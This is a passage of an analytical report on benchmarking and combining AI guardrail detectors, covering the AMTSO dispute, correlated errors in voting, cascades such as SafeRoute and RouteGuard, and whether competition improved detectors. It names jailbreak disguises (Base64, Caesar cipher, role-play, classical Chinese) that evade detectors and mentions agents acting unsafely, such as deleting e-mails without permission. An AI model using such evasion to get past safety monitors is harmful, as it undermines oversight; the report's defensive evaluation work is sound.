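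Part of the complaint concerned who wrote the rules. AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to presume that AMTSO qualified for an exemption from the strictest antitrust rules, because that exemption requires a balance of interests. The standard's list of contributors suggests that the concern was reasonable, since ten of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 version worked for security vendors and two for testing laboratories.

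The court dismissed the claims in August 2019. Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, reports in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that the judge found that the standard was voluntary and that a majority of vendors did not amount to coercion. She left open whether AMTSO qualified for the exemption. NSS Labs dropped the case that December instead of amending its complaint, and its chief executive said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced.

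In May 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew the poor results it had published for the company in 2017, admitted that they were incomplete, and apologised. The same year it removed the names of low-scoring vendors from one of its group tests, under a policy of "promote, not demote", so customers could no longer use that report to find out which products to avoid.

A standards body for detector benchmarks should therefore copy AMTSO's disclosure rules but not its membership. It could give testers and buyers together at least as many votes as vendors, and require testers to publish low scores under the product's name. Vendors would still need a right of reply, since CrowdStrike's complaint was partly justified.

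## Combining detectors by voting, cascades and routing

A buyer with trustworthy benchmark scores can combine several detectors. The detectors can all classify the same message, and the product can then take a vote or average their scores. In a cascade, a cheap detector classifies the easy messages and passes the rest to a more expensive one. A router chooses which detector classifies each message. These combinations improve accuracy only if the detectors make different mistakes.

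### Voting and correlated errors

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and that they err independently. If the product blocks a message when either detector flags it, an unsafe message gets through only when both miss it. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the detection rate is 99%. A safe message has to pass both detectors, so the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If the product blocks a message only when both detectors flag it, the detection rate is 0.9² = 81% and the false-positive rate is 0.02² = 0.04%.

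With three detectors, the product can follow the majority. If each flags a message with probability p, the chance that at least two do so is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The vote flags 97.2% of unsafe messages (p = 0.9) and 0.12% of safe ones (p = 0.02), so it beats a single detector on both measures.

Real detectors tend to fail on the same messages. To measure this, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0 for each detector. If each detector misses a share q of the unsafe messages, the correlation between their misses is

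ρ = (P(both miss) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Rearranging gives the share that both miss:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5% of harmful messages, so a system that flags a message when either detector flags it catches only 94.5%. The same formula applies to false alarms. With q = 0.02 and the same correlation, both detectors wrongly flag 1.02% of safe messages, and at least one wrongly flags 2% + 2% − 1.02% = 2.98%.

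With three detectors, a majority vote can have different catch rates at the same pairwise correlation. Suppose all three give the same verdict on half of the messages and err independently on the other half. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.5, and the vote catches 93.6%. Other patterns with the same pairwise correlation give catch rates from 85.5% to 94.5%, so a vote of three can be worse than one detector. The table uses the first pattern for the majority vote.

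| Rule | Detection, independent | False positives, independent | Detection, correlation 0.5 | False positives, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99.0% | 3.96% | 94.5% | 2.98% |
| Both of two | 81.0% | 0.04% | 85.5% | 1.02% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 0.12% | 93.6% | 1.06% |

Correlated errors are most harmful when a buyer combines detectors to remove false alarms. When two detectors must flag an input, the false-positive rate is about 25 times as high as it would be if the detectors' errors were independent.

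Under the "either" rule, a correlation of 0.5 halves both the extra attacks caught and the extra false alarms. In traffic of 100,000 messages with 1% attacks, a second independent detector would catch 90 more attacks and raise 1,940 more false alarms. With the correlation, it would catch 45 more attacks and raise 970 more false alarms. Both cases add about 22 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Lowering the threshold of a single detector would also catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, possibly at a better rate and without the expense of a second model. A fair test therefore compares the combination with the best single detector at the same false-positive rate.

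### Why the best detectors may add little to each other

Few published comparisons report how often detectors fail on the same inputs, but we can calculate this for some pairs from the disagreement counts in BELLS-O's input test. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed about 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. The table shows what each of its four closest rivals would add if the product blocked every prompt that either detector flagged.

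| Second detector | Type | Error correlation with Qwen3Guard | Extra prompts caught | Detection rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Specialised | 0.70 | 9 | 95.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 0.65 | 12 | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 0.49 | 23 | 97.0% |
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 0.44 | 25 | 97.2% |

If the detectors' errors were independent, every pair would catch more than 99.6%. The four candidates for second detector have nearly the same detection rate, but the generalist judges add about twice as many catches as the specialised detectors. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer who already runs a specialised detector might do better to add a generalist judge than the next specialised detector in the ranking. Of the generalist judges, gpt-oss-120b looks like the better addition because it flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts,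 compared with 1.7% for Ministral 3B.

Wrong labels make these correlations look higher than they are. When a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful, two detectors that correctly let it through are both scored as missing it. If 20 of the roughly 33 prompts missed by both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b were mislabelled in this way, the correlation without them would be about 0.27 instead of 0.49.

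Shared training material is a plausible cause of shared errors. Of the 18 detectors in *TRACE*, a benchmark that also tests detectors on the reasoning that models write before they answer, eight are derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from Meta's Llama models. Six of the 18, from the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families, were trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public set of rated chatbot conversations.

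*TRACE* also reports that detectors based on Qwen generally outperform those of similar size based on other families. This fits the idea that a detector inherits strengths and weaknesses from its base model, but it doesn't show whether detectors with the same base make the same errors, since two detectors with the same F1 can miss entirely different prompts. Other factors also affect the scores, since NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and the larger Llama Guard 3 both come from Llama 3.1 8B but score 86.0 and 73.1 on *TRACE*'s prompts. Granite Guardian, which comes from IBM's own models, shares more errors with Qwen3Guard than the Qwen-based PolyGuard does.

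The evidence is better for language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors correlate more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. If this holds for detectors, the top detectors on a leaderboard are poor candidates to combine with each other. However, the paper mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This rate would always be 100% for yes-or-no verdicts, which have only one wrong answer, so a tester of detectors needs to measure the share of cases that both detectors miss.

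Errors can also correlate because some attacks are hard for detectors in general. *TRACE* includes prompts disguised with encodings such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Llama Guard 1, WildGuard and Octopus, another Alibaba detector, come from three different developers and base models, but all had an F1 of zero on these prompts, so they caught none of the harmful ones. Blocking whatever any of the three flags would therefore catch none either.

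Even a small share of such attacks matters. Suppose that 5% of attacks are encoded and two detectors miss all of them, but their errors on the rest are independent. If each detector catches 90% of attacks overall, their errors have a correlation of 0.47 and the pair catches only 94.7%. An attacker who notices this can encode every request, and the second detector then adds nothing. The correlation measured on a benchmark therefore depends on that benchmark's mix of attacks.

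*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also notes that if an attacker adapts by rewriting the prompt separately for each detector, the detectors no longer judge the same text, and the usual correlation has no clear meaning. A tester would need to let the attacker work against the whole combination. The paper cites an older result that diversity measures predict a combination's accuracy only imperfectly, so a tester should measure the combination itself as well as the correlation.

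### Averaging scores

A vote discards how confident each detector was. If the detectors return scores, the product can average them and flag a message when the average exceeds a threshold. One high score and two slightly raised scores can then average above the threshold, even if only the high score exceeds it alone.

Detectors' scores must mean the same thing before they are averaged. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. Suppose one detector always outputs 0.05 or 0.95, while another stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is at most 0.325 when the first outputs 0.05, and at least 0.675 when it outputs 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the second detector therefore never changes the decision, even if it is more accurate.

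One common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 moves the probabilities closer to 0.5. The tester uses labelled messages to find the constant that makes the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is unsafe. In traffic where 1% of items are attacks, the same evidence means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Averaging the log-odds avoids part of this problem if every detector was calibrated on the same mix. The change in base rate then shifts every score by the same amount, so the operator only has to move the threshold.

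Neves and colleagues' GuardNet detector averages the probabilities from three small neural networks. One is cautious, one was trained to catch more attacks, and the third sorts messages into 15 classes and contributes the probability that a message is not benign. On their 50 test prompts, the average had an F1 of 0.92 and the best single network had 0.87, a difference of a handful of prompts. On the 200 requests in JBB-Behaviors, the average had an F1 of 0.714 and the best single network had 0.667, which is what a detector would get by flagging every request. The average also ranked the requests better, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.650, but it flagged 53% of the harmless ones, so it isn't a usable detector for that kind of request.

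### What 53 spam filters gained

Spam filtering provides a much larger test of combined classifiers. In *On-line Spam Filter Fusion* (2006), Lynam and Cormack combined the recorded outputs of 53 filters from the 2005 spam track at TREC, a US conference that runs shared tests of information-retrieval systems. Seventeen organisations had built the filters, and nobody had chosen them to work well together. The four mail collections contained 318,482 messages. Each filter received the messages in order of arrival, and received the correct label after each verdict.

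The simplest combination used the share of filters that called a message spam as its score. Another averaged log-odds, which the researchers estimated by comparing each new score with that filter's past scores:

L = log((earlier spam with this score or lower + ε) / (earlier legitimate mail with this score or higher + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 400 earlier spam messages scored no higher than the new message and four legitimate ones scored no lower, L is log(100), or about 4.6. The calculation uses only the order of a filter's scores, so one filter can use a scale from 0 to 1 while another has no fixed limits.

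Two further methods, logistic regression and a support vector machine, learned from earlier messages how much weight to give each filter. The table shows the results for all four collections together. A pair of one spam message and one legitimate message is misranked if the legitimate message gets the higher spam score.

| Method | Misranked pairs | Spam missed when 0.1% of legitimate mail is blocked |
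|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.051% | 3.78% |
| Vote | 0.028% | 1.66% |
| Average log-odds | 0.020% | 1.78% |
| Support vector machine | 0.017% | 1.29% |
| Logistic regression | 0.012% | 1.20% |

The plain vote more than halved the missed spam at the same false-positive rate, which is the relevant comparison for someone buying a detector. Lynam and Cormack picked the best single filter after seeing the results, so the comparison favours the single filter. In his later thesis, *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (2009), Lynam claims that combinations of TREC filters outperformed every other reported filter of this kind.

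Combining filters doesn't always help. In a pilot with eight open-source filters and two mail collections, only one of four combinations ranked messages significantly better than the best filter. On the smallest TREC collection, with 7,006 messages, only the vote beat the best filter significantly. Learning separate weights for dozens of filters takes a lot of labelled mail, so a company with a few thousand labelled prompts would probably do better with a vote or an unweighted average.

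A buyer can benefit from combining only a few of the 53 filters. The researchers used one email collection to choose small groups of filters and their weights, then tested the groups on other collections. On the largest, a group of three filters missed 4.2% of spam when 0.1% of legitimate mail was blocked, compared with 10.3% for the best single filter. On another, the miss rates were 1.15% and 1.78%.

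Guardrail detectors may gain less from being combined than the spam filters did. The spam filters learned continuously from correct labels, which a deployed detector rarely receives. The mail was recorded, so its senders couldn't respond to the combined filter, but someone attacking a chatbot can try again within seconds. Running several language models on every message also takes much more computation than running many spam filters on an e-mail.

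### Cascades and SafeRoute

A cascade keeps most messages away from the expensive model. If the small detector reads everything and passes on a share r, the average cost is

cost of small + r × cost of large

In the usual cascade, the small detector decides when it is confident and passes the rest of the messages to the large one. If the large detector costs eight times as much per message and receives 10% of messages, the cascade costs an average of 1.8 times as much per message as the small detector alone. But the small detector can be confidently wrong, and the large detector never sees those messages.

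Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, train a separate router to find the messages on which the large detector would help. Their small detector is Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the large one is either the 8-billion-parameter version or Granite Guardian 3 8B. For training, they run both detectors on labelled examples from WildGuard's training data and label each example by the outcome:

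| Small detector | Large detector | Where the router should send it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Small |
| Right | Wrong | Small |
| Wrong | Right | Large |
| Wrong | Wrong | Small |

Using the small detector for cases in the last row saves money, because the large detector wouldn't correct the mistake. Only cases in the third row count as hard examples, and they are rare. The team therefore had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training item, and roughly balanced hard and easy examples in every training batch.

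The router's input is the numbers that the small detector's last layer computes at the final token of the text. A small three-layer neural network turns these numbers into a score, and the system calls the large detector if the score exceeds a threshold. The small detector already computes these numbers to classify the text, so the router adds little computation. When the team replaced these numbers with features from a separate text model, the router overfitted badly.

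On WildGuard's test set, an ideal router that used the correct answers to choose between the small and large detectors would reach an F1 of 0.810, compared with 0.670 for the small detector alone and 0.705 for the large one. It would send only 5.09% of items to the large detector. It beats the large detector because it keeps the small one's correct verdicts on items the large one gets wrong. The correct answers aren't available in actual use, so 0.810 is an upper limit for a real router.

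The real router performs far worse than the ideal one. The team again uses F1, here to measure how well the router identifies hard examples. The main alternative sends an item to the large detector when the small one's probability of "unsafe" is between about 0.11 and 0.89.

| Routing F1 | Router, with Llama Guard 3 8B | Uncertainty rule, with Llama Guard 3 8B | Router, with Granite Guardian | Uncertainty rule, with Granite Guardian |
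|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six test sets | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| WildGuard, prompts with answers | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The uncertainty rule calls the large detector too often because it doesn't account for whether that detector would do better. Temperature scaling lowered the rule's average with Llama Guard from 0.35 to 0.17, probably because it made the probabilities less extreme and so put more easy items in the uncertain range. Calibration that helps averaging can therefore hurt a cascade unless the operator also adjusts the uncertain range.

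Lee and colleagues report that, with the larger Llama Guard, SafeRoute's safety F1 was comparable to the large detector's and it added less latency than the alternatives. With Granite Guardian, SafeRoute improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy on four of the six sets. On the other two, OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, it was faster but gained slightly less accuracy than some uncertainty-based rules.

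A router with an F1 of 0.54 still makes many mistakes. WildGuard's test set has 1,689 items with answers, of which about 86 are hard. The router could reach 0.54 by finding 47 of the hard items, missing 39 and sending 39 other items to the large detector needlessly. Each missed item keeps a wrong verdict that the large detector would have corrected. A needless referral usually only wastes computing time, but it adds an error if the small detector was right and the large one is wrong.

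The paper also proves a limit on the damage. If "loss" is a penalty that grows when a detector gives the correct label a low probability, then

expected loss ≤ ideal router's loss + M × √(share of items routed wrongly)

where M measures how much the two detectors' losses typically differ. This bound says little about a practical router. One that never called the large detector would misroute only 5.09% of the WildGuard items, while the router in the example misroutes 78 of 1,689, or 4.6%. The bound is almost the same for both, although one finds more than half of the hard items and the other finds none.

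The router also depends on its training data. Both this router and the ideal one sent persuasion-based jailbreaks to the large detector most often. They sent attacks with optimised nonsense suffixes there less often, perhaps because the small detector had seen many of those in training. A new type of attack might fool the small detector without producing any pattern the router has learned. Giving the router information from the large detector as well improved its accuracy, but made the system slower than running the large detector alone.

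### RouteGuard and experts for each threat

SafeRoute chooses between a smaller and a larger general detector. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead choose a detector by type of threat, arguing that one model struggles to learn very different rules. For example, an AI agent that deletes e-mails without permission has acted unsafely, even though the text contains nothing hateful or violent.

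Their system, RouteGuard, has five experts, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each expert is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on its own area. It is trained to output the categories violated in that area, or "none" if the conversation is safe or the violation belongs to another expert. The router is another Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It takes the conversation as input and outputs a list of areas, such as "agent, cyber". The chosen experts classify the same conversation, and the system combines the categories they output. If the router returns an empty list, the system labels the conversation safe without running any expert.

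The team tested RouteGuard on its own benchmark, GuardZoo, which has 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. About half are unsafe, and these fall into 15 categories, with 35% of them in more than one. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first labelled every conversation. The team accepted the models' label for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on the verdict and the categories, and people decided the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but models alone labelled 62% of it, so no person reviewed the conversations on which all three made the same mistake.

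The team held out the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation datasets to test on new sources. It trained on 80% of the remaining conversations and tested on the other 20%. The single detectors in the table were trained further on the same data. The last two rows use RouteGuard's experts with other routers.

| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, new sources |
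|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.2 | 91.5 | 87.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B alone | 89.0 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B alone | 88.2 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 66.1 |
| Same experts, graph-based router | 80.1 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 54.1 |
| Same experts, nearest-neighbour router | 71.3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 29.5 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard correctly classifies about ten more of some 5,200 conversations than Qwen3Guard alone. On new sources it is far ahead of Qwen3Guard, but its F1 is only 0.2 points above Llama Guard's. RouteGuard's advantage is clearer in naming the type of harm. On unsafe conversations from new sources, its F1 with all category labels pooled was 53.0, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard. That helps a product that responds differently to self-harm and fraud, but matters much less to one that blocks both.

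The experts seem to learn their subjects. On agent safety, the small expert has a category F1 of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single detector of the same size. But on non-violent misconduct, the single detector scores slightly higher, 82.6 to 81.5. Larger experts do only slightly better than small ones.

The last two rows of the table show that, with the same experts, a poor router lowers accuracy on familiar sources by 9 to 18 points. If the router labels an unsafe conversation safe, no expert checks it and RouteGuard misses it. RouteGuard probably also misses a cyberattack sent only to the social-risk expert, since that expert has learned to answer "none" for other areas. A false alarm requires the router to select an expert and that expert to find a violation. For a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict, RouteGuard therefore resembles the rule that requires two flags, and its detection rate can't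 exceed the share of unsafe conversations that the router sends to an expert. Because the router and the experts share a base model, an expert may confirm the router's false alarms more often than an unrelated detector would.

An operator could reduce the misses by running a lightweight general detector on everything the router labels safe, but this would cause more false alarms. RouteGuard with the smallest router might benefit most, because its accuracy is 86.3%, below the 87.4% of a single Qwen3Guard of the same size.

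The system is unlikely to need less compute than one detector. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the router alone is as large as the single detector it competes with, and the experts add to that. Mo and colleagues report no latency or cost. The experts' small size helps when a new threat appears, because the developer can train one more and leave the others unchanged. In a simulation that added threats one at a time, this preserved accuracy across categories better than repeatedly retraining a single detector. However, the team updated the router each time with a 20% sample from all the areas, so the developer has to keep old data. A single detector might also forget less if its retraining included such a sample.

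The team also tried five experts that each covered every category and differed only in their random training seed. A larger router clearly helped the specialised experts but hardly improved this version, because the five detectors were so similar that the router had little to choose between.

### Choosing a combination on one set and scoring it on another

A developer who combines detectors has many more chances to score well by luck than one who enters a single detector. The 24 content-moderation systems in BELLS-O form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, and the choice of voting rule and threshold adds more options.

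A router that uses a different detector for each category shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 24 detectors all have a true detection rate of 90% in each of 11 categories, and that each category has 100 harmful prompts. The standard error in each category is three percentage points. A developer builds a router that sends each prompt to the detector with the highest score in its category. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, these winners will score about 94% on average through luck alone, and so will the router when the developer tests it on the same prompts. Averaging over the 11 categories doesn't remove the error, because the developer has picked a lucky winner in each. On new prompts, the router will catch 90%, the same as any one of its detectors.

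Choosing a threshold has a similar effect. GuardNet's F1 on its 50 prompts rises from 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.92 at 0.65, the best value in a search over those same prompts. On JBB-Behaviors, the best possible threshold is 0.80 and gives an F1 of only 0.714, so 0.65 can't score higher there. Part of the drop comes from the different kind of prompt, but Neves and colleagues themselves warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

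To avoid this, a developer can divide the labelled data into three parts:

| Part | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|
| Training | Fit the router, the weights and any calibration |
| Selection | Compare combinations, then fix the members, the voting rule and the thresholds |
| Test | Score the chosen combination once |

The developer should also use the selection part to choose the best single detector and set its threshold for the same false-positive limit, then score both that detector and the combination on the test part. Otherwise the combination may look better merely because it flags more. A plain vote requires no fitting, so it needs only the selection and test parts.

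As with single detectors, a random division isn't enough. All variants of one request should go into the same part, and ideally the test part comes from sources absent from the other two, as GuardZoo's two held-out datasets do. None of the three parts should overlap with the individual detectors' training data. If the developer changes the combination after seeing the test score, the test part has become selection data, and the next test needs new prompts.

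## Whether competition has made guardrails safer

The claim that competition among developers makes AI systems safer depends on three assumptions: competition raises benchmark scores, detectors with higher scores catch more harm of new kinds, and catching more reduces the harm that the whole system does. There is a fair amount of data on the first assumption, less on the second and very little on the third.

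### Rising scores

The two BELLS benchmarks seem at first to show a year of progress. For the first, published in July 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised products and six generalist judges on more than 5,000 jailbreaks and 990 plain prompts, which were divided into harmless, borderline and harmful. In their composite score, avoiding false alarms effectively counts for half, and catching plain harmful prompts and catching jailbreaks count for a quarter each.

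| System | Type | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judge | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | Judge | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

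(The original table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The paper's separate rates for plain prompts average 66.5% for Lakera Guard, which the main table lists under jailbreaks. The columns above follow the separate rates.)

NeMo caught about as many plain harmful prompts as GPT-4 but scored lower, mainly because of its false alarms. LLM Guard scored 0.700 despite missing nearly every plain harmful request, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.500. Every judge scored higher than every product, but this finding is uncertain because Mistral Large led NeMo by only 0.005, and NeMo's margin of error was 0.075.

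In BELLS-O, the following year, the best specialised detectors tied with the best judges on moderation. Almost everything about the test had changed, so this result doesn't show that the detectors had improved.

One difference is the list of harms. The 2025 list included requests for professional advice and requests about government decisions, but the 2026 list has neither. GPT-4 caught only 30.0% of the advice requests and 73.3% of the government ones. Removing these two categories alone raises GPT-4's average over the 2025 list from about 85% to 92%, close to the leading rates in BELLS-O.

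The selection of detectors also changed. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, the specialised detectors in BELLS-O's top moderation groups, were not in the 2025 test. Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately picked products that GuardBench had left out, which excluded IBM's Granite Guardian. Waibl and colleagues no longer ran most jailbreak detectors on plain harmful requests.

Two detectors, Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard, classified plain prompts in both tests. Llama Guard 4 is a downloadable model with fixed weights, so its scores give a rough comparison of the tests' difficulty. It caught about 63% of the plain harmful prompts in 2025 and about 69% of BELLS-O's hand-written and published ones, so the later prompts may be slightly easier. Lakera Guard's detection rate rose from 66.5% to 89.6%, which is more than easier prompts would explain. But its false-positive rate also doubled, from 10.1% to 20.3%,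 so some of the gain appears to come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts.

A better measure is to compare successive generations of the same detector on one fixed test set. The results for the Llama Guard family are mixed. The second version scored about 14 points lower than the first on ToxicChat in both papers that tested them. The fourth did clearly better than the third in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), which tests whether detectors recognise unsafe behaviour in the records of two AI agents. The false-positive rates below are derived from the paper's other figures.

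| Detector | Detection, OpenClaw | False positives, OpenClaw | Detection, Codex | False positives, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 40.2% | about 2% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.0% | about 5% | 34.0% | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, as a judge | 87.5% | about 21% | 78.8% | about 26% |

This is a real gain on a fixed set of items, and a few extra false alarms can't explain it. But the newer model is 50% larger and uses a newer base model, and Meta released both guardrails for chat rather than for agents.

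Even clear improvement from one generation of detectors to the next wouldn't show that competition caused it. Detectors get much of their ability from the general-purpose models they are built on, which improve for other reasons. Training sets have also grown. According to *TRACE*, the first Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples in 2023, WildGuard on 86,759 in 2024, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard on 514,617 in 2025 and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million in 2026. Competition may have encouraged developers to collect more data, but cheaper synthetic text would have had a similar effect. Isolating the effect of competition would require a comparison with a field where developers had the same models and data but no leaderboard, and it is hard to think of one.

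### Unseen harm

Qwen3Guard's steep fall on Young's new prompts is a reason for caution about the second link, although much of the fall probably happened because the prompts were of a different kind. AI agents are a clearer case because the harm often lies in what the agent does, not in any offensive or dangerous text.

Zheng and colleagues tested detectors on whole records of agents' actions. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 19.1 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 8B had 15.7, while GPT-5.4 had 84.4. Qwen3Guard's makers trained it to judge conversations, so its low score here doesn't mean it fails at the job it was built for. But a buyer who saw it at the top of a moderation ranking could not tell from that ranking that it is nearly useless for judging agents' actions.

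Generalist judges have a similar problem at a higher level. *OSGuard* (2026) tests how well models classify single actions by computer-use agents as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 79.9%, and made no mistakes on ordinary actions from an existing benchmark. But the best model's F1, averaged over the classes, was just 0.48 on actions that are unsafe only because of an extra constraint in the situation. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary actions would not have revealed this weakness.

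These tests change the type of task. To find out whether a detector catches new attacks on the same task, a tester needs to know when each attack appeared. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that most jailbreak datasets have no dates. Its own dataset samples jailbreaks day by day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website that listed current ones, so a tester can train a detector on earlier attacks and score it on later ones. Harmless requests also change over time, so a detector's false-positive rate can drift even if nobody invents a new attack.

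### A guardrail retrained on live traffic

The most detailed evidence on new threats comes from a deployed product. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that employs some of them. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter detector built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Sangfor deployed the first version, v0, on 30 March 2026 and retrained it whenever a new kind of threat got past it.

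Each round goes through these steps:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Some threats come from customers, such as a bank that sees gambling requests get through. Others come from software that looks for clusters of messages unlike anything in the training data.
2. Several language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new type of harm, the harmless ones cover the same topic.
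3. A second program checks the labels and runs the current detector eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the detector gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new detector from the base model on all the data kept so far.
5. The new version goes live if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than five points. If it falls short, the system trains it further or writes new examples.

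A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. The company faced 15 new threats between April and June, and the system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The paper follows six of these threats: three new disguises for harmful requests and three harms that the training data had not covered. The test items come mostly from real traffic and are separate from the training data. The table shows F1 at four points.

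| Threat | v0 | Just before its own round | After its own round | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

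Training a detector on a threat nearly solves it, and the gain lasts through later rounds. Training on other threats helps much less. The gambling score rose by fewer than eight points over three rounds aimed at other threats, then by almost 39 in the round aimed at gambling. If this is typical, detectors mostly learn the threats they are trained on, and how quickly a vendor finds new threats matters more than its score on old ones.

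A higher F1 score can mean that a classifier catches more harmful requests or that it flags fewer harmless ones. On gambling, v0 caught only 42.6% of harmful requests, and its successor caught 98.9%. On role-play, v0 already caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless messages. Retraining reduced that false positive rate to 1.7%, which helps legitimate users but stops hardly any additional harm.

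Ming and colleagues also ran every version on six older public benchmarks. From v0 to v6, five scores rose and one fell by 0.2 points, so the new training did no lasting damage. The score on OpenAI's moderation set dropped by four points in the gambling round but later recovered. The next table averages scores on the same six benchmarks and the six new threats for Sangfor's detector and some of its rivals.

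| Detector | Public benchmarks | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 72.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 32.0 |
| Sangfor v0 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Sangfor v6 | 86.8 | 97.9 |

These results give some support to the second link. Rivals with better public scores mostly do better on the new threats, though the small YuFeng-XGuard is the main exception. A buyer who used public scores to avoid ShieldGemma would have been right. But between v0 and v6, Sangfor's own detector gained 40 points on the new threats and only 1.5 on the public benchmarks, so a buyer would have learned almost nothing from those benchmarks about the difference between the two versions.

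The comparison with rivals favors Sangfor. The company chose threats that its live product had missed and that other detectors also struggle with, and trained only its own detector on them. Much of the traffic is in Chinese, which puts Llama Guard and ShieldGemma at a disadvantage. What counts as misinformation about territory also depends partly on whose policy applies, so Llama Guard 3's F1 of 0.9 on that set probably reflects Meta's list of harms more than the model's ability to detect them. As an independent check on the three disguises, the team also tested v6 on attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers, where it scored between 92.4 and 97.1.

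The study shows that a detector classified sampled messages correctly, but it does not measure harm, such as how many harmful answers customers' chatbots gave before and after each update.

### Harm from the whole system

Testing the third link requires running the detector together with the model it protects. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review with its own experiments, did this for nine guardrails in 13 configurations. It used nine kinds of jailbreak and two open chat models, Llama 3 8B and the less cautious Vicuna 13B. An attack counted as a success only if the guardrail let it through and GPT-4o rated the model's answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

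The table shows four detectors that check the user's prompt. "Let through" is the share of attacks that the detector passed as safe.

| Detector | Let through, Llama 3 | Attack success, Llama 3 | Let through, Vicuna | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 64.9% |
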